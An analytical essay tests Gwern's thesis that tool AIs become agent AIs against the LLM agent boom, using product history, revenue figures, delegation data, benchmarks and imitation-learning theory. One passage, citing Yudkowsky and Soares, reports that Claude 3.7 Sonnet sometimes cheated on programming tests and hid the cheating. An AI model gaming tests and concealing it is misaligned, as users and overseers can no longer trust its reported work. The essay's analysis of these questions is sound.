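# The LLM agent boom of 2023–2025 as a test of Gwern's agency thesis

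## What did Gwern predict, and what would count as a test?

People who write about AI safety distinguish a Tool AI, which only gives answers or recommendations and leaves a person to act on them, from an Agent AI, which carries out actions, observes the results and chooses what to do next. For a long time this was mostly a theorists' distinction, but it became a commercial one with large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions. The chatbots that made LLMs famous in late 2022 answered questions. Over the next three years, developers connected the same kind of model to web browsers, command lines and mouse pointers, and sold many of the results as agents. The open-source program AutoGPT was among the early examples of these connected systems.

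In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that something like this would happen. The essay makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The economic claim is that users and competition will favour agents, because agents deliver results without waiting for a person. The intelligence claim is that being able to choose actions also makes an AI better at learning and at answering questions. The *'tech economics' directory* on Gwern's website dates the essay to 2016, years before the chatbots, so the boom of 2023–2025 is a mostly fair test of it. However, Gwern has kept editing the page, which now mentions GPT-4, so not every line in it is a forecast from 2016.

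### Karnofsky's distinction

Gwern was answering Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell would not recommend a charity that worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI. One of his complaints was that the charity took it for granted that a very capable AI would be an agent. (Gwern's page dates Karnofsky's essay to May 2013. The essay carries an update from September 2012 and cites papers from that year, so 2012 is right.)

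Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then shows the user what A is, what it would probably cause and which alternatives also score well, while an agent executes A. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. Since programmers can usually separate calculating from executing, Karnofsky thought that almost any AI could run as a tool, and that a very powerful one would then be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe".

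He had already heard the objection that people would build agents anyway, to outrun their rivals. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was security against such people. He was proposing a way to deal with them, which does not rebut the forecast that agents would be built. In Gwern's version of the forecast, this would happen even without reckless programmers, because ordinary customers would rather not carry out the last step themselves.

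### The economic claim

The argument starts from speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup of a process when engineers accelerate one part of it:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the fraction of the total time that the part takes up, and s is how many times faster it becomes. Gwern applies the law to a trading algorithm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. The machine's share is then p = 0.5. Make the machine infinitely fast, so that p/s shrinks to zero, and the speedup is 1/0.5 = 2. No improvement to the algorithm can do better than double the speed. (Gwern also writes that eliminating a step which takes 10% of the time raises output by at most 10%. The formula gives 1/0.9, so about 11%.)

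More important for the thesis, the incentive to remove the person grows as the AI improves, even if the person works as well as before. Suppose a job takes nine hours of machine work and one hour of human checking. Dropping the checks saves a tenth of the time. If the machine becomes ten times faster, its work takes 0.9 hours, and dropping the checks cuts the total by more than half. At some point, Gwern argues, a firm may accept an AI that is worse than the person in many respects because it is so much cheaper or faster. The firm also takes on a new risk. Gwern finds the trading disaster at the firm Knight Capital unsurprising because a high-frequency trader cannot keep many people in its trading loops and stay profitable, and when the software malfunctions, losses mount before anyone understands the fault.

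Human involvement can make a system less accurate as well as slower. In advanced chess, human players consult chess programs during the game. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players who were not grandmasters could win by leaving most of the play to several programs and choosing among the moves they suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick, and the human contribution shrank to preparing openings. Chess is a favorable case for the thesis, though, because its rules never change and anyone can measure which program is stronger, which is true of few office jobs.

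The arithmetic rests on a view that customers want results and that advice is a stand-in for them. Gwern points out that somebody who opens Google Maps would be happiest to arrive without driving, and that an investor wants the profit more than the tip. Gwern's commercial example is YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one based on reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. The work's lead author said in 2019 that it had brought YouTube's largest single-launch improvement in two years. YouTube made this choice on its viewers' behalf, so the example is better evidence about competition between firms than about what users ask for.

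### The intelligence claim

Gwern regards this as the more important half of the essay. Learning and inference involve many choices, and a system that makes them well should outperform one that cannot make them. An agent can choose which parts of its input to read closely, how long to compute before it answers, which outside resources to consult (a database, a search engine, other software) and what data to gather next.

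A toy problem illustrates the benefit of choosing data. A system has to find the point on a line from 0 to 1 where the correct label switches from "no" to "yes", to within an error of ε. If labelled points arrive at random, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them. If it can choose the points, it can request the label at the middle of the remaining interval, halving the interval each time, and needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels. For a precision of one part in a thousand, that is about ten labels instead of a thousand. Gwern cites gains of this size from research on active learning, in which a system selects its own training examples.

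A bigger example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. It was a tool when it first learned to predict moves from records of human games. Then it played against itself, explored positions that appear in no human record, and improved from professional to superhuman strength. Gwern adds that a system that learns only from experts has gaps in its knowledge of situations experts never enter. For example, Go programs trained only on human games could respond badly to strategies so poor that no human in the data had tried them.

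Gwern also argues that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, and calls this "superset" argument a trivial proof. An agent can always decline to act, so when actions don't help, it can just answer and match the tool, and when they do help, it can beat the tool. Gwern makes this conditional on the agent having enough data to learn where acting is useless and stop, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploring.

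The proof depends heavily on those conditions. It is about the best possible agent and the best possible tool, but a customer in 2024 was choosing between actual products. An agent that has not yet learned when to stop acting can easily be worse than the plain model inside it. Gwern grants part of this, saying that agents are harder to build and may need far more computation to train, and that their advantage is in the performance they eventually reach.

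The word "action" is also a problem, because Gwern applies it to the attention mechanism, by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input. Practically every LLM relies on attention, so by that standard even a chatbot that never touches the outside world takes many actions, and the claim is close to true by definition. The version worth testing concerns outward actions, such as running a search or executing code and reading the result.

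### Two qualifications and a rival forecast

Gwern concludes from the economics that agents will "systematically be preferred over Tool AIs unless they're considerably worse". That important proviso is the reliability exception. Gwern also concedes that unusual situations, legal regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about failures that hit many systems at once may "slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", but writes that even then "the pressure will always be there".

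The engineer K. Eric Drexler made a rival forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to arrive as a wide range of services for bounded tasks, including the service of developing new services. Gwern's page sums this up, a little loosely, as the view that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Drexler counted task-focused agents among the products, and his doubts were about a single general agent with broad goals. The practical incentives to build one looked "surprisingly weak" to him, because the services could supply everything people wanted from it.

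Drexler also separates decisions by tempo. He agrees with Gwern that in trading or missile defence, speed favours handing control to the machine. In high-level strategy, the stakes are higher and there is time to think, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Drexler concludes that senior people will keep their authority and lose little by doing so. This is a good objection to the argument from Amdahl's law, which applies only when speed matters. It is a weaker objection to the chess example, where the human's judgement was itself the problem.

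Four years later Drexler reviewed his forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He thought the services picture still fitted, but that LLMs had brought general agents closer than he had expected and that their development now "seems likely". He also drew a lesson that counts against the intelligence claim, that systems "can learn without striving and acting", since LLMs had picked up broad knowledge and skill with little or no practice in any environment.

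### The scale between answering and acting

Most real products lie somewhere between a pure tool and a pure agent. If a company's website has a fault, for example, an AI can answer a question about the likely cause. It can propose corrected code for a programmer to read and paste in. It can edit the file and run the tests itself, but wait for the programmer's approval before each change. Or it can fix the fault unsupervised, and the programmer finds out afterward.

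On Karnofsky's definition, answering and proposing are both tool behaviour. An AI that acts with approval executes the action itself, so it is an agent, but one with a human in the loop, a person who must approve or correct its steps before work continues. A single product can sit at several points on the scale if, for instance, it may read any file but must ask before deleting one. Tool and agent are clear concepts at the extremes but get muddled in the middle, according to a remark in the discussion below the online post *Tools want to become agents*. The post itself, whose title is easily confused with Gwern's, makes a different argument, that a clever tool's best plan for almost any goal is for people to turn it into an agent.

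People were moving software up this scale before LLMs. A system administrator, commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, describes routinely writing software that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible. Karnofsky similarly suggested that an AI's requests to collect data could skip particular steps of human review once those steps clearly worked as intended. Drexler, writing about AI research and development, distinguishes participating in each step, which slows the work, from guiding it (setting objectives and judging results) and monitoring it for trouble, which do not. So a person who no longer approves each step may still be in charge in important ways.

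### Four tests

One test is whether developers add actions to their models. The economic claim would be in doubt if the makers of strong chatbots had kept them as advisers, or had added actions and then withdrawn them without being legally required to. A positive result would support the claim only weakly, because adding a feature takes little effort and Drexler also expected bounded agents.

Gwern's thesis can be tested by checking whether paying users choose agents and then give them more freedom. Product launches and price lists that use the word "agent" cannot settle this. It would count against Gwern if customers stayed with systems that only give advice when agents were available at a similar price and error rate, or if they bought agents but kept approving every step however good the agents became.

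One test of Gwern's intelligence claim is whether a model does better when it can act than when it can't. The comparison has to use the same model, because a new agent that beats an old chatbot may simply contain a better model. The claim would be weakened if search and code execution made no difference, or if the gain vanished once the non-acting model received the same documents and computing time. Gwern's claim also has a stronger version, that practice at acting improves a model even on questions it answers without acting. Experiments could well support the basic claim without supporting this version.

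Testing whether people leave the loop as errors fall requires measuring both the error rate and the amount of human approval. If errors stay high and people keep checking, the reliability exception applies and the thesis has not really been tested. If errors fall a long way but people check just as much, the thesis has failed in that market. The result that would most favour Gwern over Karnofsky is people dropping their checks sooner than the error record justifies, since Karnofsky pictured review ending only after the steps had proved reliable.

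No outcome could refute the sentence about pressure taken alone, because if agents failed to spread, one could say that something was holding the pressure back. Gwern also sets no date and puts no number on "considerably worse". On military drones, for example, he expected the Pentagon to slide away from its promise to keep a human in the decision loop, and he reports that it had begun to do so in its papers by 2019. If the Pentagon had kept its promise, the essay's concession about regulation and fear would have covered that too.

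Testing the claim requires defining "considerably worse" for a particular task. One way is to compare the cost of a check with the cost of the errors it catches. A ten-minute review by a worker who costs $60 an hour costs $10. If a missed error costs $1,000, the review pays for itself as long as it catches more than one error per hundred tasks. Below that rate, a self-interested firm should drop the review, and a firm that keeps it year after year despite being legally free to drop it is a counterexample. Pressure should also be visible before full adoption, for example in users switching off approval prompts or companies lobbying against rules that require them. If agents were legal and reliable in some market and nobody there did anything like this, it would be reasonable to conclude that the pressure was absent.

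## Did developers and customers turn chatbots into agents?

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a model that answered questions in text. About two weeks later Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, posted a program called Auto-GPT on the code-sharing site GitHub, which let the model pursue a goal by itself. Around the same time Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, tried to get GPT-4 to run a whole company. He gave up on that but kept a short program for working through tasks, which a friend named BabyAGI (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*).

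### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Each program is a scaffold, meaning ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly, runs the actions the model chooses and returns the results to it. If the goal is to find a room for a 40-person workshop for under $500, BabyAGI's task list might start with one entry, "list possible rooms". The scaffold sends GPT-4 the goal and that entry, and GPT-4 lists three rooms. The scaffold stores the list in a database that serves as its memory. It then sends GPT-4 a second prompt, containing the goal and the latest result, to get new tasks such as "find the price of the library room" or "check that the church hall seats 40". It uses a third prompt to have GPT-4 sort the tasks by priority, then takes the new first entry and starts again.

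KDnuggets' *Baby AGI* (2023) calls these three steps the execution, creation and prioritization agents, though each is only a prompt to OpenAI's models. BabyAGI's documentation, which Konwinski (2023) copies in *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects*, describes the loop as infinite.

Nakajima's original version did not act on its answers. It could write "find the price of the library room" but could not look the price up, so GPT-4 had to answer from what it had learned in training. If it made up a price, that price went into memory like any other result, and later tasks built on it. By Karnofsky's definition this version was barely an agent, since it only wrote text, though it chose its own next question. Other developers soon published versions that acted on the internet. AutoGPT could browse the web and write and run code.

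AutoGPT quickly became the number one project on GitHub. According to Kahn, people used the programs to look for sales leads, research products, prepare podcasts and debug software. Many others got nothing useful. In *You Shouldn’t Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, Chatterjee collected complaints from users. Some said AutoGPT had repeated one loop all night, others said it had finished none of their tasks, and one had spent $10 for no result.

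Each step added to the bill because it was a paid call to GPT-4. OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of prompt and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of reply. At those prices, a step that sent 4,000 tokens and received 500 cost 15 cents, so a task with 50 such steps cost $7.50 whether or not it succeeded. A person using the chatbot would have noticed the loop by the third repetition and stopped.

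The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On AutoGPT* that the program had accomplished more or less nothing. He allowed that some people found it good for market research, but the favourable reports were mostly about things that GPT-4 or Bing could already do. He still thought its faults were ordinary ones that tinkering would reduce, and that people would turn models into agents whatever anyone advised. So he wanted them to do it early, with weak models, to avoid an "agent overhang", in which a much stronger model becomes an agent overnight before anyone has practised with weaker ones.

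### What the companies released

A week before AutoGPT appeared, OpenAI had announced its own version of the idea, ChatGPT plugins, which let the chatbot use other companies' services. A developer described a service in a standard format, and when a user's question seemed relevant, the model could send the service a request and use the reply in its answer. Konwinski notes that the first partners included Slack, Wolfram and Zapier. OpenAI itself supplied a web browser and a code interpreter. In June 2023 OpenAI gave outside programmers a more general feature, function calling. The model outputs a structured request, for example "get the weather, city: Oslo", and the programmer's own software controls whether it runs. Scaffolds no longer had to extract the model's chosen action from free-form text.

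OpenAI withdrew plugins, which had not caught on, in the spring of 2024. It steered users towards GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that could also call outside services. By then, browsing and running code were ordinary features of the chatbot.

Later products gave models whole working environments. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin, which took on entire programming jobs using a command line, a code editor and a browser. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of computer use, which let its model Claude look at screenshots, move a mouse pointer and type. With computer use, a model can in principle operate any program built for people, including the many that have no interface for other software, but the test version was slow and made many mistakes. In December Google released Project Mariner, a research prototype that operates websites.

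OpenAI's Operator followed in January 2025. It used a web browser on OpenAI's servers to fill in forms and place orders, and handed control back to the user for passwords and payments. Deep Research, released in February, searched the web for many minutes, using the results of each search to choose the next, and then wrote a report with citations. Although it took many actions, its output was still advice. In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator's browser, Deep Research's methods and a command line in a single mode called ChatGPT agent, and it closed Operator soon afterwards.

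Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025 and made it generally available in May. It runs on a programmer's machine, where it reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and uses error messages to guide its next changes. OpenAI's Codex, which reached customers the same spring, could also work on a copy of the code in the cloud and return finished changes for review.

None of these companies went back to selling only advice, and neither of OpenAI's retreats meant giving up on AI that acts. Gwern's economic claim therefore passes its easiest test, though launches and GitHub stars reflect supply and curiosity more than demand.

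### What customers paid for

Programming provides the best evidence of demand. The investment firm Menlo Ventures (2025) estimates, as reported by SaaStr, that businesses' spending on AI for coding rose from $550 million in 2024 to $4.0 billion in 2025. But $2.3 billion of the 2025 total went on code completion, which is a tool in Karnofsky's sense because the model suggests the next few lines and the programmer accepts or ignores them. So at the end of the test period, agents and app builders had at most $1.7 billion of the market, which was less than code completion but up from almost nothing a year earlier.

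This changed within months. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement in February 2026 that Claude Code's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of the year. Its weekly users had doubled in six weeks. Gartner's *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum* puts the business market for coding agents at $9.8–11.0 billion a year as of April 2026. In November Menlo Ventures estimated that Claude Code and Codex had a combined run rate of $24 billion, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. These figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because a run rate in one month is not comparable with a year's spending, but agents clearly now earn more than code completion did in 2025.

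Most of these numbers come from interested parties. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, and the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing gave no revenue for individual products. It did disclose, as Amplifying's *Claude Code* notes, that the top 5% of business users of Claude Code spent about 20 times as much as the average business user who did not use it. (FutureSearch repeats this as if it were true of all Claude Code users, which would be far more impressive.)

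Two measures of use do not depend on Anthropic's accounts. According to FutureSearch, a mid-2026 survey by the software maker JetBrains found that 39% of developers used Claude Code at work and 16% used Codex. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 225.8 million public code contributions on GitHub to agents, 83% of them to Claude Code. The 83% share is less reliable, because Amplifying counts individual commits for some agents but pull requests, which can bundle many commits, for Codex. The total still shows that programmers let agents write code and publish it in their own projects.

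Anthropic's staff have gone further than most customers. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In Gwern's terms, the person has become the slow part of the process. These employees make the product and presumably pay nothing for it, so they illustrate heavy use rather than what an ordinary firm would buy. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews at 58 client companies, where the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. Companies seldom do that for a novelty, although Anthropic was interviewing its own customers.

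### How much people delegate

Customers who buy an agent don't necessarily hand it whole tasks. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, tries to measure whether users hand over whole tasks. Claude itself reads samples of anonymised conversations and sorts them into five types. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. Anthropic classes these conversations as automation, along with "feedback loops", in which the user mainly passes back corrections. It classes the other three types as augmentation. In these, the user works on a task with Claude, has Claude check their work, or uses Claude to learn.

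The edition of January 2026, by Anthropic (2026), gives these shares for Claude.ai, the chat product:

| Sample | Directive | All automation | All augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

Anthropic's *Economic Index* first interpreted the August figure as a sign that users were trusting Claude with more autonomy. Three months later, more than half of the rise had reversed. Anthropic then concluded that the trend was still upward but that the August figure had overstated its speed. It suggested that new features, such as memory and file creation, had encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. Augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026, to 53%, according to PPC Land.

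In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had joined at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced group delegated less and worked through tasks with Claude more. They also succeeded more often, even on similar tasks. This finding fits Gwern's thesis less well, because if familiarity led people to step back, the experienced users should have delegated more. However, the data exclude people who tried Claude and left, and early adopters may bring work that needs discussion.

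Chat data is also an imperfect measure of the spread of agents. "Translate this document" is a directive request, but Claude can fulfil it without taking any outward action. The people keenest to delegate have also been leaving the chat window. If users delegate 40 of 100 tasks, then move 20 of those 40 to Claude Code, the delegated share of chat tasks falls from 40% to 25% (20 of 80), although people are delegating as much as before. The March edition reports that coding did move in this way, but that can't fully explain the drop between August and November 2025, which occurred across many kinds of work.

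In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) used a classifier to score how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and in Cowork, an agent for office tasks. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when asking for the same kind of output. For instance, producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, but a median of one human prompt in Claude Code. A gap remained when the same class of model did the work, so a better model cannot explain the whole gap. Self-selection might explain it, since people who want to delegate will choose the product made for it.

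Anthropic benefits if readers believe that delegation is growing, because it charges many customers by the token and agents use a lot of tokens. It also designed the categories and built the classifier. But it published the reversal after August and the finding about experienced users, neither of which helps its sales pitch.

The June edition also bears on Gwern's premise that people want results and only tolerate advice. Anthropic surveyed users and linked about 9,700 of them to their usage data. When asked what they hoped for from an economy shaped by AI, over half wanted to collaborate with it on work that felt meaningful, and just over half wanted it to take over the tedious parts of their jobs. The premise seems right for tedious work but doubtful for work that people like doing.

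### Acting and wanting

In 2023, while AutoGPT was still getting stuck in loops, people on the forums where the original argument had taken place tried to judge who had been right. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, one commenter credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing generative AI but thought Gwern was winning, because people were making the models into agents as fast as they could. Elsewhere in that year's debate, another commenter thought both sides were fairly wrong, because the models were far more general than the tool camp had expected but were hardly agents at all. This commenter had assumed that so much general ability would require agency.

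A third participant said the agent forecast would prove badly wrong if, in five years, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete and no coordinated slowdown explained it. Such systems would be unable to carry out long series of actions without people or to learn as they went. The deadline is 2028, but agents already work for hours on a codebase, which rules that outcome out.

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, sided with Gwern in *AGI isn't just a technology*. He added that solving a hard problem usually means setting subgoals, so developers who want better problem-solving will build systems that set their own. A sceptic replied that LLMs showed surprisingly little agency for their intelligence, and that alignment theorists had never predicted the gap. Another commenter answered that LLMs were full of agency. Somebody had connected OpenAI's model to a command line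 within weeks of its release in June 2020, start-ups such as Adept had followed, and OpenAI now had plugins, all because agency made the models more useful. This was "exactly as predicted", the commenter wrote. The sceptic replied that LLMs use tools when given them, but have no discernible drive to change the world and do nothing more once they have responded.

The commenter and the sceptic could both be right, because they meant different things by "agency". The commenter meant acting when asked, while the sceptic meant wanting something and pursuing it unprompted. A coding agent that fixes a fault, runs the tests and stops has plenty of agency in the first sense and may have none in the second. Gwern's economic claim needs only the first, since a customer who pays for a repaired website doesn't need software with goals of its own. "Want" in the essay's title is a figure of speech for the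 pressure on the people who build and buy tools. The sceptic's complaint does count against anyone who expected intelligence to come with drives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doubt that the two kinds of agency will stay separate. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book, they write that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of their examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tests and, according to users, hid the cheating. The example shows that training rewarded behaviour that neither Anthropic nor the users had requested, but it is weaker evidence of a lasting goal, since the model was still working on a task that somebody had set.

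### Investors or customers?

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the labs build agents because "it makes business sense", since users want them and investors are excited. Their evidence is mostly what companies said about themselves, such as OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, and Microsoft's developer conference, which was devoted to agents. Companies say such things to attract capital as well as customers, so a sceptic could argue that investors' enthusiasm drove the boom and that users never asked for agents.

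For 2023 this is largely right. Kahn reports that by that April Adept had raised $415 million and Inflection, which was also building an AI assistant, had raised $225 million. At the time, free programs like AutoGPT could barely finish a task. Investors were still counting on far more demand than customers had shown in February 2026, when Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1* gives its revenue run rate at the time as $14 billion, so the valuation was about 27 times annualized revenue.

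Investors were not paying for most of the usage, though. If they had been, sales should have stayed small or cost far more than they brought in. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the same half-year and notes that the company still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. He calls the company profitable, but that overstates its results. Rijo puts the half-year's net loss at $80.7 billion, which is still $8.3 billion after excluding a non-cash accounting charge of $72.4 billion. Some investors may have paid for part of the usage indirectly, since Anthropic's customers include start-ups that spend venture capital.

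Customers also react to price. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says that some organisations have pulled back from Claude Code because of its running costs, as one would expect of buyers spending their own money and checking what they get for it. In programming, then, investors invested first and paying customers followed. Agents that browse and shop for people have no comparable sales record, so the objection is still a serious one for them.

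## Did the ability to act make the models more capable?

Gwern's intelligence claim is that an AI able to choose its actions will also learn and answer better. People discuss this half of the thesis less, perhaps because revenue and user counts are good evidence of demand but can't be used to test it. Developers also rarely publish comparisons of the same model with and without the ability to act, because they tend to release a better model and new abilities together.

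### Access to the web and practice at using it

OpenAI published a useful comparison in April 2025 using BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The question writers started with a fact and described it through details that nobody could search for directly. One question requires finding a paper from a particular language-processing conference, published between 2018 and 2023, whose first author studied as an undergraduate at Dartmouth and whose fourth author did so at the University of Pennsylvania. Anyone who has the title can confirm it in minutes, but finding it could mean checking author backgrounds for thousands of papers. The writers also checked that a few simple Google searches didn't turn up the answer and that OpenAI's existing models got the question wrong. People working without AI spent up to two hours on each question and gave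 up on about 70% of them.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without browsing | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o with browsing | 1.9% |
| o1 without browsing | 9.9% |
| Deep Research | 51.5% |

GPT-4o answered about 16 more of the 1,266 questions correctly with a browser than without one. The o1 model, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, got five times as many right without a browser as GPT-4o did with one. Deep Research, which OpenAI had trained with RL to browse, answered more than half. On these questions, web access alone added little, and the big gain came with a system trained to use it. Will Brown draws the same lesson for agents generally in his talk *Training Agentic Reasoners* (AI Engineer, 2025), arguing that a good loop around the model is not enough and that reliable tool use takes training that rewards the behaviour the job requires.

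The comparison can't isolate the effect of that practice, though. Deep Research also had a stronger underlying model than GPT-4o and used far more computing time on each question, and OpenAI disclosed that its training data included tasks like those in BrowseComp. The comparison lacks scores for Deep Research's underlying model with a browser but no training in browsing, and for Deep Research with the browser switched off, which would help separate these effects. The question writers also threw out questions that GPT-4o (with or without browsing), o1 or an early version of Deep Research could answer, which pushed both of GPT-4o's scores towards zero. Those scores therefore understate how much a browser helps GPT-4o with ordinary questions, such as looking up tomorrow's train times.

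Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts in many subjects, allows a cleaner comparison, because some developers report scores for the same model with and without tools. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with code execution and web search. Google reported 37.5% and 45.8% for Gemini 3 Pro that November. These gains come from acting, although the runs with tools also had access to more documents and probably used more computing time. Search can also turn up leaked answers.

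In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% with tools for Claude Fable 5.2, far above Gemini 3 Pro's score with tools a year earlier. The gain reflects a better model as well as better use of tools. Most of the earlier progress on the exam didn't depend on tools. The best score was about 8% when the exam came out in early 2025, and models without tools gained roughly 29 points by November 2025, whereas tools added 8 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score. Acting could have contributed much to those 29 points only through practice during training.

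### Why imitators get lost

An LLM first learns by imitation, predicting the next word of text that people wrote. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), which Gwern's essay cites in a footnote, showed why gaps in an expert's examples are especially harmful on long tasks. Once an imitator makes a mistake the expert would not have made, it can end up in a situation the examples don't cover, where it is more likely to make another.

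Suppose an imitator has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step while it is on familiar ground, and the task has T steps. In the worst case, one mistake leaves it lost for all the remaining steps. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

An imitator that has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong at each step, and never recovers, makes about 5 mistakes on average in a 100-step task, compared with 0.1 for one that recovers at once. Without recovery, doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number of mistakes. The published bound, T²ε (the number of steps squared times the error rate), is looser but grows in the same way.

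*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner attempts the task itself, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the right action, and the learner trains on the old and new examples together. After several rounds, the training data includes the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. If the learner can usually recover from a mistake within a few steps, its expected total error grows in proportion to T rather than T². The method beat earlier ones at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

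The same problem affects LLMs because most published text is finished work. Programmers upload code that runs, but seldom a record of the wrong guesses they made while writing it. A model trained mostly on finished programs therefore sees few examples of someone noticing a mistake and backing out of it. Running the model as an agent makes this worse, because it has to continue a transcript of its own mistakes. If the last three entries are the same failed search, a fourth is a plausible continuation, which would explain AutoGPT's loops. In 2025 the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a similar explanation of why the agents of 2023 failed and later ones worked. He wrote that the early models had learned mainly by imitation, and that RL then let their successors practise recovering from their own errors.

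*Teaching AI to reason* describes how developers train a model to reason. They give it a problem, such as a maths puzzle, and ask for a chain of reasoning. If the answer is correct, they adjust the model to make that kind of reasoning more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025, with its R1 model, that reinforcement learning (RL) could develop such reasoning, which Raschka calls a really big deal in *The State Of LLMs 2025*. When the model is an agent, its attempt at a problem can also include searches, commands and error messages. RL needs a reward that a program can calculate, so developers began with maths, logic and code. A passage on Willison's blog (2025) adds factual questions that take several searches to answer, and suggests that companies probably trained their "deep search" models this way.

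RL uses a score where DAgger uses an expert's advice, but in both the learner trains on situations that its own actions led to. The theory therefore supports Gwern's view on learning from one's own attempts, but it doesn't show that RL is the only way to learn from them. Lee's explanation is plausible for the same reason, though it is hard to test on commercial agents because the later ones also used larger models with longer context windows.

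### Thinking for longer

Gwern's list of useful actions includes choosing how long to compute before answering. In 2016, researchers studied this in small neural networks, some of which learned to spend more steps on the hard parts of a problem. Reasoning models now do something similar in words. They can try an approach, check it, drop it and start again, and may write many pages on a hard problem.

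In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) thinks that long chains of reasoning learned through RL have probably sped up AI progress in general. He adds that some recent models keep improving when they get more computing time per task than they ever had in training. Those models have learned something about how to use time, beyond just writing answers of a certain length.

The dates fit this too. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and its top score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that at first only OpenAI's models improved faster. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar factor in late 2025. Many people credit that second acceleration to coding agents that help Anthropic's staff build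 AI. Nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL for reasoning reached Anthropic later, since each company's progress sped up only once. Either explanation would fit the views of Gwern, who also expected AI systems to get better by helping to design AI systems. But two accelerations, each with several possible causes, are weak evidence.

Thinking for longer counts as acting only in Gwern's broad sense. A chatbot that reasons for ten minutes and then gives advice is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition, so this evidence supports the intelligence claim but doesn't rule out a very capable Tool AI.

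### How much of the intelligence comes from prediction?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build useful agents, and he doesn't insist on keeping humans in the loop. His objection is that training a large model to predict static data is hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence. He likens the resulting model to a forklift. Developers of a chatbot such as GPT-3.5 used 99.9% of the computation to build the forklift and the rest to build a light adapter that made it useful, and on this view an agent is another adapter.

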